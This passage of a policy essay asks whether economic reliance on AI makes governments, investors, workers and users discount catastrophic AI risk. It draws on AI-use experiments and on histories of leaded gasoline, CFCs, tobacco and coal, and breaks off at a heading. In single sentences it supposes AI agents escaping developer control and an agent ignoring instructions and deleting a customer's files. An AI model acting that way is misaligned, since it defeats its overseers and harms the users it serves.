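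The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and that companies face no penalty for missing the December deadline.

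The government's response to the auditors' reports could eventually show how seriously it takes the danger. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer can't reliably stop its agents from escaping. An official who had knowingly accepted the risk would already have decided how much was too much, and would act if the finding exceeded that limit. An official who was discounting the risk would more likely question the auditor.

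### Europe postpones

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay part of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, would apply from as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, would apply from as late as August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and that simpler rules would make European business more competitive.

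The Commission was accepting a longer period without certain protections for a stated economic gain, and neither of its reasons was that AI is less dangerous than it had thought. The delayed rules have little to do with catastrophic risk. A separate part of the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including loss of human control. Those duties began in August 2025, and the proposal did not change their start date.

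Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that the EU was among those calling for limits on AI in the same week that Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. European officials have less to lose by speaking openly about catastrophe, because nearly all the frontier developers that a global limit would restrain are American or Chinese. The view that economic dependence leads governments to discount AI's risks predicts this difference. But it doesn't predict that Europe would loosen its other rules, since Europe's economy depends less on AI than America's does. In loosening them, European leaders were trying to protect an industry they hoped to have, much as the makers of leaded gasoline defended the additive when it was new.

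### Who pays if the boom ends

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow money for chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout and that if one developer failed, others would take its place.

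Later that month he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession, adding, "We can't afford to go backwards". The two statements are compatible, because one company can fail while the industry's spending continues. But lenders who read both could reasonably conclude that the government would prevent an industry-wide collapse even if it let OpenAI fail.

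Such a belief would weaken one of the scrutiny view's main mechanisms. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion for a data center, and there is a 10% chance that the borrower defaults and half the money is lost. The bank expects to lose $50 million, so it would pay $1 million for an investigation that might spot a bad project. If it is sure the government would cover the loss, it expects to lose nothing and skips the investigation. A government that openly guarantees loans can insist on inspecting the borrowers, as deposit insurers inspect banks. But if the government denies it will ever pay, it has no such right, even though it may end up paying anyway.

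Sacks's second statement also shows economic dependence in an official's own words, and the quoted sentences don't mention China. It is about a recession, however, not a catastrophe. An official who fears a recession more than anything has a motive to discount catastrophic risk, but the statement alone doesn't show that Sacks discounted it.

### Growth or China?

Officials who resist slowing AI development usually say that China would win. This could be their real reason, or they could be giving it because it sounds more respectable than money. One can distinguish the two by asking what a slowdown would cost if China slowed down too.

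Let *D* be the growth and revenue a country loses by slowing down, regardless of what others do, *R* the extra loss if its rival keeps going, and *S* the value it places on the added safety. A government refuses to slow down alone if *S* is smaller than *D* + *R*, and refuses to slow down together with its rival if *S* is smaller than *D*. *S* is probably larger in the second case, since two countries slowing down would remove more of the danger than one.

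Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 4 for a country acting alone and 6 for two acting together. A government worried mainly about China might have a *D* of 1 and an *R* of 7. It would refuse to slow down alone, because 4 is less than 1 + 7, but agree to a joint slowdown, because 6 is more than 1. A government that depends on AI for growth might have a *D* of 8 and an *R* of 0. It would refuse both, because 8 is more than either value of *S*. Both governments refuse to slow down alone, so we can't infer the motive from that refusal. Refusing a joint slowdown would be evidence against rivalry as the motive, but it wouldn't prove dependence, because a government that sincerely thinks the danger is tiny has a very small *S* and would refuse too.

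A few events would pull the two explanations apart:

| Event | If economic dependence drives policy | If rivalry drives policy |
|---|---|---|
| China offers a slowdown that both sides can inspect | Refuses | Accepts |
| Nvidia asks to sell better chips to China | Approves | Refuses |
| Chinese developers fall years behind | Keeps rules loose | Tightens rules |
| AI companies' revenue collapses while China keeps pace | Tightens rules | Keeps rules loose |

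Chip sales provide some evidence that revenue, and not only rivalry with China, shapes American policy on AI. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. That December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there in return for 25%. A government that cared only about beating China would be unlikely to allow the sale of better chips. But Trump excluded Nvidia's newest chips, and supporters of the sales also appealed to rivalry, arguing that the sales would keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology.

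At his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump had a chance to propose that both countries slow down AI development. He said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). This suggests that fear of China was not his only reason for pressing on, though he may have thought that neither country could check whether the other had slowed down, or that the country in the lead had no reason to bargain.

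In some historical cases, only one of the motives was present. The tobacco states, which had revenue at stake but no rival, protected the revenue without disputing the danger. The American government faced a rival but had no revenue at stake when it exploded nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind that the fallout posed no danger, although it knew more about the hazard than it told them. In 1990 Congress apologized and set up a fund to compensate them. Rivalry alone was evidently enough to make officials minimize a danger in public. The United States stopped testing in the atmosphere when the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop too, as the formula predicts for a government with a large *R* and a small *D*.

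Members of Congress would make a larger sample than two governments or two historical cases. They all face the same rivalry with China, but some represent districts with many data centers and others represent districts with none. If members of the same party rate the danger of AI lower, or vote against safety rules more often, after construction begins in their districts, the rivalry can't be the reason. It would be best to compare each member's views and votes before and after construction begins, because companies may choose to build where politicians already like them.

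## Whether workers, investors and users worry less as they rely more

Politicians also listen to voters, and a growing number of voters earn money from AI, own shares in AI companies or use AI at work. If relying on AI makes these people less worried about it, they will put less pressure on governments to restrain it. AI is too new for anyone to have observed this over a working life. The closest evidence is research on what people whose income depends on oil and coal think about climate change.

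### Oil workers in Norway

A sizable share of Norwegians work in the fossil fuel industry. Tvinnereim and Ivarsflaten (2016), in *Fossil fuels, employment, and support for climate policies*, compared these workers' views on climate policies with everyone else's. Fossil fuel workers were less likely to support policies that would cost their industry a lot, but they were as likely as other people to support policies that would cost it less. In the University of Bergen's *Climate policy*, Ivarsflaten argues that climate policies will probably fail if people think they destroy jobs, and that such policies should open up jobs in related fields, such as geothermal energy.

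These workers look more like people who knowingly accept the risk of climate change than people who have talked themselves out of believing in it. Someone who had stopped believing in climate change should see no point in even a cheap climate policy. But a worker could support geothermal energy for the jobs without believing the planet is warming.

An earlier Norwegian working paper, *Fossil Fuel Employment and Public Opinion about Climate Change* (2014), found that people who worked with fossil fuels accepted mainstream climate science significantly less than the general population did. So Norwegian oil workers seem to differ from other Norwegians both in what they believe about climate change and in what they are willing to give up.

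The job may not have caused the difference in belief. Suppose 20% of Norwegians doubt climate science, and doubters are twice as likely as others to take a job in oil. A third of oil workers will then be doubters, even if nobody changes their mind.

The North American Association for Environmental Education (NAAEE) summarizes a survey of 164 Norwegians training to be teachers, many of whom used to work in petroleum. Those with closer ties to the industry were more skeptical about climate change and less keen to teach it. If salary alone had sustained their doubts, the doubts would probably have faded after they changed careers. They may have been skeptical before they worked in oil, or may still have friends and relatives in the industry.

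Comparisons of whole countries and regions show the same pattern. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *WRP FocusOn Climate* (2023) reports that people in countries that rely significantly on fossil fuels, for energy or for export, are less likely to see climate change as a threat. The lack of concern is often concentrated in the regions that produce the fuel. Toews and Suvorov (2025), in *Learning with Economists in Petro-Rich Economies*, found more skepticism in the fossil-fuel-rich regions of Russia than elsewhere. These comparisons are harder to interpret because such places also differ in their schools, newspapers and politics, any of which could affect what people believe.

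### When the coal jobs went

A better test is to study people who had an economic stake and lost it. Coal mining in the United States provided one, because the industry shed a large part of its workforce between 2012 and 2016. *Facing the Hard Truth* (Campa and Szucs, 2026) identified 84 counties that had more than 300 coal mining jobs in 2012, 48 of which had lost at least half of those jobs by 2020. It compared how people in those 48 counties and the other 36 answered a national survey question about climate change in 2012 and 2022.

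In 2012, belief in climate change was almost the same in both groups, at 49% of respondents in the counties that were about to lose their mining jobs and 52% in the others. Over the next ten years, belief rose by 9 to 13 percentage points more in the counties with layoffs, depending on which controls the researchers used. The sample is small, with about nine respondents per county in each year, and only two of the five estimates are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

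Mass layoffs also make a place poorer, which could change people's opinions by itself. To check this, Campa and Szucs looked at counties where factories had laid off many workers. Those layoffs barely affected climate beliefs. The effect of coal layoffs was 7 to 11 points larger, and the difference was significant in every version of the analysis. Coal layoffs also had no detectable effect on party affiliation or on views about abortion and gun control, so the counties had not simply moved left. Changes in local newspaper coverage did not seem to explain the result either.

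Campa and Szucs attribute it to people's desire to protect their self-image. A person whose income depends on coal and who accepts climate change has to think of herself as contributing to the harm, and she can avoid this by doubting the science. Unlike dread, this motive could explain why an AI engineer would discount the danger more than the retired teacher in the earlier example. The teacher isn't helping to build AI, so he can believe AI is extremely dangerous without thinking less of himself.

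One weakness of the study is that miners alone can't account for a rise of around 10 points, since the threshold of 300 jobs is only about 1.2% of an average coal county's population. Most of the change must have come from their relatives and neighbors, or from people who just thought of their county as a coal county. Campa and Szucs accept this and extend their explanation to whole communities.

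The survey question is a bigger problem, because it mixes belief with policy. Respondents counted as believers only if they chose an answer that said climate change was real or established and that someone should act on it. Another answer called for more research before any action. A woman who accepts the science but fears for the local mine has a reason to choose that one. After the mine closes, she has much less to lose from action, and she may switch answers without having changed her mind about the climate. That would be the pattern Tvinnereim and Ivarsflaten found in Norway, not motivated discounting.

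Skeptics may also have moved away to find work. Campa and Szucs had no direct data on migration, so they checked 23 characteristics of the respondents and counties, such as age, education and income. Hardly any had changed differently in the two groups, which makes a large exodus of one type of person unlikely. But skeptics may still have left more often than other people of the same age and education.

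Even taken at face value, the effect of the layoffs is small compared with the effect of politics. In 2012, Republicans in these coal counties were 22 percentage points less likely than other people to believe in climate change, and by 2022 the gap had grown to 44 points.

Kurronen (2025), in *Economics of climate attitudes in oil-rich regions*, found nearly the opposite for oil. In American counties with oil reserves, people were less likely to attribute climate change to humans, as the discounting view predicts. But support for climate policies was higher where current dependence on mineral extraction was high, and it did not rise in oil-rich regions where mining's share of income had fallen. This could fit with the coal study if an industry's history matters more than current wages. Campa and Szucs cite Edgard Dewitte's finding that a long history of oil and gas extraction has lasting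 effects on a community's climate beliefs. If he is right, towns with new data centers may not discount AI's dangers much yet, even if the data centers pay a lot of tax, and towns that have had them for forty years may keep discounting those dangers after the tax revenue is gone.

### Giving people shares at random

Investment is easier to study experimentally than employment, because researchers can give people shares at random. Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to a randomly chosen group of likely voters and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), they reported that this raised the group's vote for parties more supportive of the peace process by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points.

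The assets were worth about $50 to $100, and one vote wouldn't have changed their price, so participants weren't voting to protect their money. Jha and Shayo found that trading made them more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions for peace. This small stake made people take a danger more seriously, as the scrutiny view predicts.

The result may not carry over to AI, because the result depends on what makes prices fall. Conflict threatened the Israeli economy, so traders who followed the market learned to worry about conflict. Chipmakers' shares fell on 14 September 2026 because investors thought somebody might slow AI down. A new Nvidia shareholder who learned from the share price in the same way would worry about a slowdown. An investor in a whole-market fund might learn less, since shares in several companies that buy Nvidia's chips rose that day.

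Owning shares can also make people more comfortable with the system that produces the returns. In a later experiment in England, Shayo and the political scientist Yotam Margalit gave people money to invest in shares for several weeks. The participants moved to the right on questions such as whether people deserve what they earn, apparently because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less.

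Neither experiment involved a danger that could kill the shareholders. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several Wall Street analysts and investors about such a danger in the week when Anthropic insiders warned that AI might destroy humanity. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said investors did not care, and that whether a company might end civilization doesn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on revenue. If anything, the warnings made AI companies more attractive, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips and would profit from that demand, had made much the same prediction that week.

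Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was less worried about the end of humanity than about a failure like CrowdStrike's. That security company lost a substantial part of its market value after it released a faulty software update. Some investors did see a financial risk in the talk of doom, according to the investor Paul Kedrosky. They feared it might lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs.

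This evidence comes from a few interviews rather than a survey, and people can be indifferent to a risk at work without believing it is small. As with companies' annual reports, an estimate of extinction risk doesn't help anyone choose between investments, so investors will mostly scrutinize failures a company could survive. That scrutiny could still help with catastrophic risk when the same fault can cause both survivable failures and catastrophes. For example, investors have reason to care about an agent that ignores instructions and deletes a customer's files, and a more capable agent with the same fault could do far more damage.

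### Half an hour with ChatGPT

The best evidence on AI users comes from an experiment that Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran in Britain in July 2023. They recruited 1,041 working-age adults through the polling company YouGov, encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT, and told the other 537 not to. In a survey that typically took 28 minutes, everyone improved a rude and badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two texts on universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. They then said whether they agreed with several statements about AI and how likely they were to lose their jobs to it.

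| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Technology is likely to replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% |
| I am likely to lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% |

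The first four differences are statistically significant, and the two on jobs are not. The share who saw AI as a threat to humanity fell by 10.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. Haslberger and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, that using AI would make people more negative about it, so they are unlikely to have steered the analysis toward this result.

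Although the ChatGPT group became less worried about AI's risks to humanity, they became more supportive of government help for workers who lose their jobs, especially training. They also placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others might not.

This is the only experiment discussed here that randomly varied AI use and then asked about a danger to humanity as a whole. It measured the effect of use rather than dependence, so it does not prove the discounting view. Half an hour is too short for someone to come to depend on a chatbot. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, but only 30% used it every week and 23% said they never did. None of them would have lost anything if the government had banned it the next day.

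A simpler explanation is that participants learned about ChatGPT's limitations by using it. In 2023 it made obvious mistakes, and someone who had pictured a superhuman machine might reasonably have become less afraid after watching it struggle with a law school test. When participants later wrote about AI and jobs in their own words, those who had used ChatGPT put slightly more emphasis on its limitations. But how well a chatbot edits an email is very weak evidence about whether a much more capable system could escape human control ten years later.

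They may also have come to like ChatGPT and let that feeling shape their other judgments about it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Many then rated the risks as lower, although they had read nothing new about them. The great majority of the participants who used ChatGPT found it useful, and their opinions of its benefits and dangers moved in opposite directions, as the heuristic predicts. This would be a real bias, but it doesn't require a financial stake, so it could affect hundreds of millions of people who use AI for free.

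The version of *Rage against the machine?* that the *Journal of European Public Policy* accepted (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025) emphasizes support for training and similar policies, and its abstract leaves out the more positive attitudes to AI. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) mentions them, along with the researchers' caution that AI was still new to most workplaces in mid-2023. People who try a 2026 model might find it more impressive and more frightening than a 2023 one.

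Haslberger's *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?* describes a larger study planned for the United States and Germany, with 3,000 people in each country. Participants will watch one video in which AI acts as either a helpful coworker or a competitor, and another in which experts make good or bad predictions about its economic effects. This should show whether people respond more to their own experience or to what experts tell them. The study is about social policy, so it may add little on catastrophic risk.

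### Heavy users in 2022

George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In *Substance or Spectacle?* (2026), he analyzed a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022 in which about 5,100 employed Americans said how much they expected AI to affect workers over the next twenty years. Of these workers, 71% expected a major impact on workers in general, but only 40% expected one on themselves.

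Ford examined whether the gap between those figures depended on how much people used AI. He reasoned that if heavy users were motivated to reassure themselves, they would focus on AI's limitations and conclude that it couldn't do their jobs. Instead, among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy users also expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of light users. Among workers who did not expect a major general impact, about 9% of both heavy and light users expected one on themselves.

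Pew's survey covered jobs, not catastrophe, and it is weak evidence even of worry about jobs. The answer options distinguished a major impact from a minor one, but a major impact can be good. Ford treats expecting a major impact as a worry, but a heavy user might expect one because she thinks AI will make her much more productive. If heavy users meant that, his result is compatible with the British experiment, in which people who used ChatGPT became more likely to say that people like them would benefit.

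It's also unclear what AI the heavy users were using. Ford counts workers as heavy users if they reported using AI at least several times a day, and 35% did. But ChatGPT was two weeks old at the time, so most of these people must have been thinking of things like voice assistants and recommendations on their phones. Ford describes heavy users as people who have watched AI tools hallucinate and improve rapidly, which fits users in 2026 much better than users in 2022.

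Finally, these people were not randomly assigned to use AI. Ford adjusted for industry, age, income and several other traits, and the difference hardly changed. He acknowledges that some workers may use AI more because they already connect it with their own jobs, and that heavy users may work in jobs that AI will change more. For example, people in information technology were 16 points more likely than people in hospitality to expect a major personal impact, after allowing for what they expected for workers in general, and they may have been right.

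### What the polls can and can't detect

Americans' concern about AI stayed about the same from 2023 to 2025 as use spread, though it should have fallen if using AI calms people down. Pew has regularly asked Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

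A rough calculation shows that this is consistent with the British experiment. Suppose that starting to use ChatGPT makes a person 10 points less likely to be concerned, which is about the effect that Haslberger and colleagues found for the threat to humanity. Another 16% of adults started using it between 2023 and 2025, so national concern would fall by 10% of 16 points, or 1.6 points. Pew recorded a fall of 2 points, which could just as easily be sampling error. News about AI, whether good or bad, could also hide an effect of this size.

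The larger change came between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and concern rose by 15 points. Few Americans had used it by then, so most people were presumably reacting to what they had heard about it.

Worry also has to be strong enough to influence a vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research in which the public broadly favored strict regulation of AI but ranked it low compared with other issues. When an issue ranks low, lobbyists and officials influence policy more than public opinion does. Dependence could therefore weaken the pressure for AI rules without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. For example, a man who relies on AI to run his small business could still think it might end in disaster, but choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

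### Taking the tool away

A company could test fairly cheaply whether reliance on AI biases its employees. It would give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its teams, wait a year for them to build their work around it, and then withdraw it from some of those teams, also chosen at random. Before and after each step, it would ask everyone how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

The first lottery prevents self-selection, because enthusiasts can't choose to get the assistant. The second separates learning from motivated discounting. Employees who had learned that AI is less capable than they feared would still know this after losing the assistant, so their estimates of the danger should stay low. If employees had instead played down the danger because they relied on the assistant, their estimates should rise again once it is gone, as belief in climate change seems to have done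 in the coal counties.

The test would need separate questions about the size of the danger and what to do about it, which the climate survey did not have. A question about an unrelated danger, such as a pandemic, would also help, because people who have just lost a useful tool might become gloomier about everything. The test would cover only reliance on a tool at work, since an employee whose pension is in AI shares would keep that stake throughout.

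### People whose work AI threatens

People who would gain from an AI slowdown could have the opposite bias from a chipmaker's shareholders, who have a motive to doubt that AI might kill everyone. An illustrator who is losing commissions to image generators would earn more if governments restricted AI for any reason, so she has a motive to believe that it might. Believing in a problem because one likes the remedy is the reverse of solution aversion.

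But the illustrator also has a motive to believe that AI is overhyped and that clients will soon come back to her. That belief is more comforting, and it would make her think a catastrophe less likely, since AI would have to be very capable to take over the world. So we can't tell whether the threat to her job will make her more or less worried about a catastrophe.

A translator who has watched AI go from producing nonsense to taking most of her work has seen firsthand how fast it can improve, and a plumber hasn't. If she rates the danger higher than the plumber does, part of the difference may come from evidence rather than bias.

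Most experiments on this have concerned policy. Haslberger and colleagues describe one from Spain, in which Aina Gallego and colleagues told people about the risks new technology posed to jobs. These people became more supportive of slowing technological change, but not of compensating workers who lost out. In a series of American studies, Baobao Zhang found that similar information changed people's beliefs about automation without changing the policies they wanted. So fear of losing work may create demand for a slowdown, which would give people a motive to exaggerate the risks of AI.

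The British experiment provides limited evidence on whether people who fear for their jobs exaggerate AI's dangers. Among participants without a university degree, using ChatGPT raised the share who expected to lose their jobs for lack of technological skill from about 6% to 14%. The share of this group who called AI a threat to humanity fell by 7 percentage points, though it should have risen if fear for one's job makes AI seem more dangerous in general. Among graduates, it fell by 12 points. With only about 200 non-graduates in the experiment, neither the fall among them nor the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

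## What ended earlier periods of denial

Illustrators and translators might gain from limits on AI, but they have little power to get them adopted. General Motors, which had a great deal of power, suddenly had a reason in 1970 to want lead out of gasoline, and within four years the American government had begun to remove it.

GM had helped create the market for lead. It co-founded the Ethyl Corporation and earned money on almost every gallon of gasoline sold, according to a history published by Type Investigations (2000), an American newsroom. GM sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. By then scientists had shown that cars caused much of the smog in Los Angeles. The carmakers had responded in the mid-1950s by secretly agreeing to share pollution-control technology and to publicize nothing about it without each other's approval, so none of them could gain by building a cleaner car first. The Justice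 Department sued them in January 1969, and they gave up the agreement that September.

On 14 January 1970 GM's president, Ed Cole, announced that the company would meet the coming clean-air laws with catalytic converters. These use metals such as platinum to turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases, but lead from gasoline coats the metals and stops them from working. A former GM engineer interviewed for *Converting the masses* (Environmental Protection, 1999) gives Cole much of the credit for persuading fuel companies to sell unleaded gasoline.

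People's estimates of the cost of switching to lead-free gas tended to suit their interests. ToxicDocs' *Who foots the tab for lead-free gas?*, a February 1970 *Business Week* article, reports that the American Petroleum Institute estimated that converting refineries would cost $4.2 billion. John Logan, whose company hoped to sell refiners new equipment and sell carmakers converters, called such figures "self serving". Ethyl, which got about 40% of its sales from lead additives, insisted that cars could meet the smog limits on leaded fuel, and its engineers had adapted a car to prove it.

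### Lead left before most people believed in the harm

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several pollutants from new cars by 90% within about five years, and nearly all of them chose catalytic converters. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered gas stations to offer unleaded fuel. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes most of the eventual decline in lead to drivers replacing old cars with new ones whose converters couldn't tolerate leaded fuel. This change did not depend on anyone accepting that lead harmed children.

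The EPA also issued a separate rule in December 1973 to reduce lead in gasoline to protect health. Opponents called it unnecessary because converters would get rid of leaded gasoline anyway. The two officials who drafted it explain in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that they wanted insurance in case somebody invented a clean car that ran on leaded fuel, as Ethyl was trying to do. Opponents also warned that the rule could close as many as 50 refineries. One small, old refinery closed, possibly for other reasons.

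Ethyl and DuPont, which also made the additive, sued the EPA. In 1974 a panel of judges agreed with Ethyl that the EPA had to show "actual harm". The full court overruled the panel in 1976 and held that "significant risk" was enough. For leaded gasoline, this ended Kehoe's rule that harm must be shown before anyone acts, 51 years after he proposed it.

The most famous evidence of harm came six years after the EPA acted. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and pediatrician, collected baby teeth because they store lead and so show how much a child has absorbed over several years, which a blood test can't. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on tests of intelligence and language, although none had symptoms of poisoning. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* calls this the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure lowers IQ.

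*The Case of Deborah Rice* (Needleman, 2008) includes a profile of Needleman by Liza Gross, who recounts that two psychologists who had testified for the lead industry accused him of scientific misconduct in 1991. After open hearings, a committee at the University of Pittsburgh unanimously cleared him. Also in 1991, American health officials lowered the threshold for excessive lead in a child's blood to 10 micrograms per 100 milliliters. The threshold had been 60 micrograms before 1970.

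### Why large refiners changed sides

In 1981 the Reagan administration set out to relax the rules on lead in gasoline, and most refiners supported it. Several large refiners had already paid for equipment that made high-octane gasoline without lead, and they then realized that keeping the rules would force their smaller competitors to pay for it too. Loeb argues in *Leading the Charge* that this interest, together with public anger, turned many refiners against deregulation just as they were about to win it.

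The EPA tightened the rules in October 1982 and let refineries trade the right to add lead to gasoline. A refinery could put 1.2 grams of lead in a gallon, above the limit of 1.1, if it paid another to use only 1.0. Trading gave small refiners some relief and let large ones sell the rights they didn't use.

The EPA's economists then calculated what a much lower limit, of 0.1 grams, would be worth. According to Type Investigations, their superiors had asked one of them, Joel Schwartz, to study small refiners as a step toward bringing lead back, and he studied the effect on people's blood instead. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, gave these figures for 1986:

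| Effect of the lower limit | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Savings on car maintenance | 914 |
| Savings on fuel | 187 |
| Medical care and special teaching for children | 600 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 222 |
| Less heart disease and stroke in men | 5,897 |

The EPA refused to rely on the heart disease research because it was so new. The agency didn't need it, because lead corrodes engines and exhausts, and the savings on repairs alone exceeded the whole cost of cutting lead. Drivers still preferred leaded gasoline because it was cheaper at the pump. In a 1983 survey, about 15.5% of the cars that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded, which ruined their catalytic converters.

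The rules had produced some of the best evidence. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in gasoline fell by half, and the amount in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Blood lead also rose each summer, when people drove more. Kehoe had been unable to find an unexposed population for comparison, but the phase-down let researchers compare the same country before and after.

The United States banned leaded gasoline for cars from 1996. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002 and that the last country to sell it, Algeria, stopped in July 2021. Many light aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Ethyl's leaders seem never to have changed their minds. After the 1976 ruling, one of its executives called the case the worst fanaticism since the New England witch hunts.

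### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont made more CFCs than any other company.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont then helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years, and warned that industries worth $8 billion a year, and 200,000 jobs, depended on CFCs. Like Kehoe and the tobacco executives, the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

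Consumers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, other brands followed, and the American government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The switch was fairly easy because other propellants worked. But European governments refused to follow, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market. They had too many factories, and for more than a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation.

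In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped found a lobbying group to oppose them. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would destroy from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. With the estimate that low, an honest company could have been as calm as DuPont was in 1983.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that, if CFC production kept growing, ozone would fall significantly in almost every scenario. That September DuPont supported an international limit. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 an expert panel found that ozone was already thinning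 over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

### What changed DuPont's mind

DuPont said it had simply followed the evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe think political pressure, science and profit were all necessary, and the order of events helps distinguish their effects.

DuPont had identified substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s but did not bring them to market, so having them did not by itself change its position. They would sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal. Under a ban, customers would hardly notice the higher price. If the coolant in a $600 refrigerator costs $1, a substitute at eight times the price adds $7. A ban would therefore turn a barely profitable business into a good one, especially for a company with DuPont's skill in chemistry.

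The ozone hole frightened the public, but in 1986 scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. The strongest evidence against CFCs came from research flights reported just after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The hole seems to have mattered mostly because it made regulation likely. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had already sued the EPA and won a promise of a decision on CFCs by 1986. As NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* points out, without a treaty American companies would have faced limits that their foreign rivals did not. DuPont had already faced that disadvantage with spray cans.

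Expected regulation therefore looks like the most direct cause of DuPont's change. The ozone hole made regulation more likely, and substitutes made it easier to accept. European producers knew about the same hole and could read the same papers, but they still had a market for spray cans and faced weaker pressure from their governments. They accepted limits reluctantly, and only if production could keep growing for a while.

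DuPont's reading of the science also shifted with its business. It stressed the uncertainties until it had decided to stop making CFCs, and by 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to move faster. The evidence had become much stronger in the meantime, so the change of mind may have been honest. But DuPont was less receptive to warnings about the products it planned to sell next. In 1990 it opposed a ban on HCFCs, substitutes that are less damaging to ozone than CFCs but still harmful, and told Congress to be skeptical of claims about alternatives. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, lobbied the EPA to promote its newest coolants and hold off more environmentally friendly ones.

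### How lawsuits opened the tobacco files

Tobacco companies had no profitable substitute for cigarettes, and it took lawsuits to end their denials. Smokers began suing in the 1950s and nearly always lost, often because juries thought they had chosen the risk. In 1994 states began the lawsuits that led to the 1998 settlement. Juries could not fault a state for choosing to smoke, and states could afford years of litigation. Minnesota's case forced the companies to hand over some 35 million pages of documents.

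In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the main tobacco manufacturers, broke with the others by settling with 22 states, admitting that smoking causes cancer and handing over its own files. It had the least to lose if the industry's defense collapsed and the least money to keep fighting. Two years later Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer.

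Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling for more than thirty years when the files came out, so they were too late to inform most smokers. They mostly changed what the companies could plausibly say in court.

### Four cases side by side

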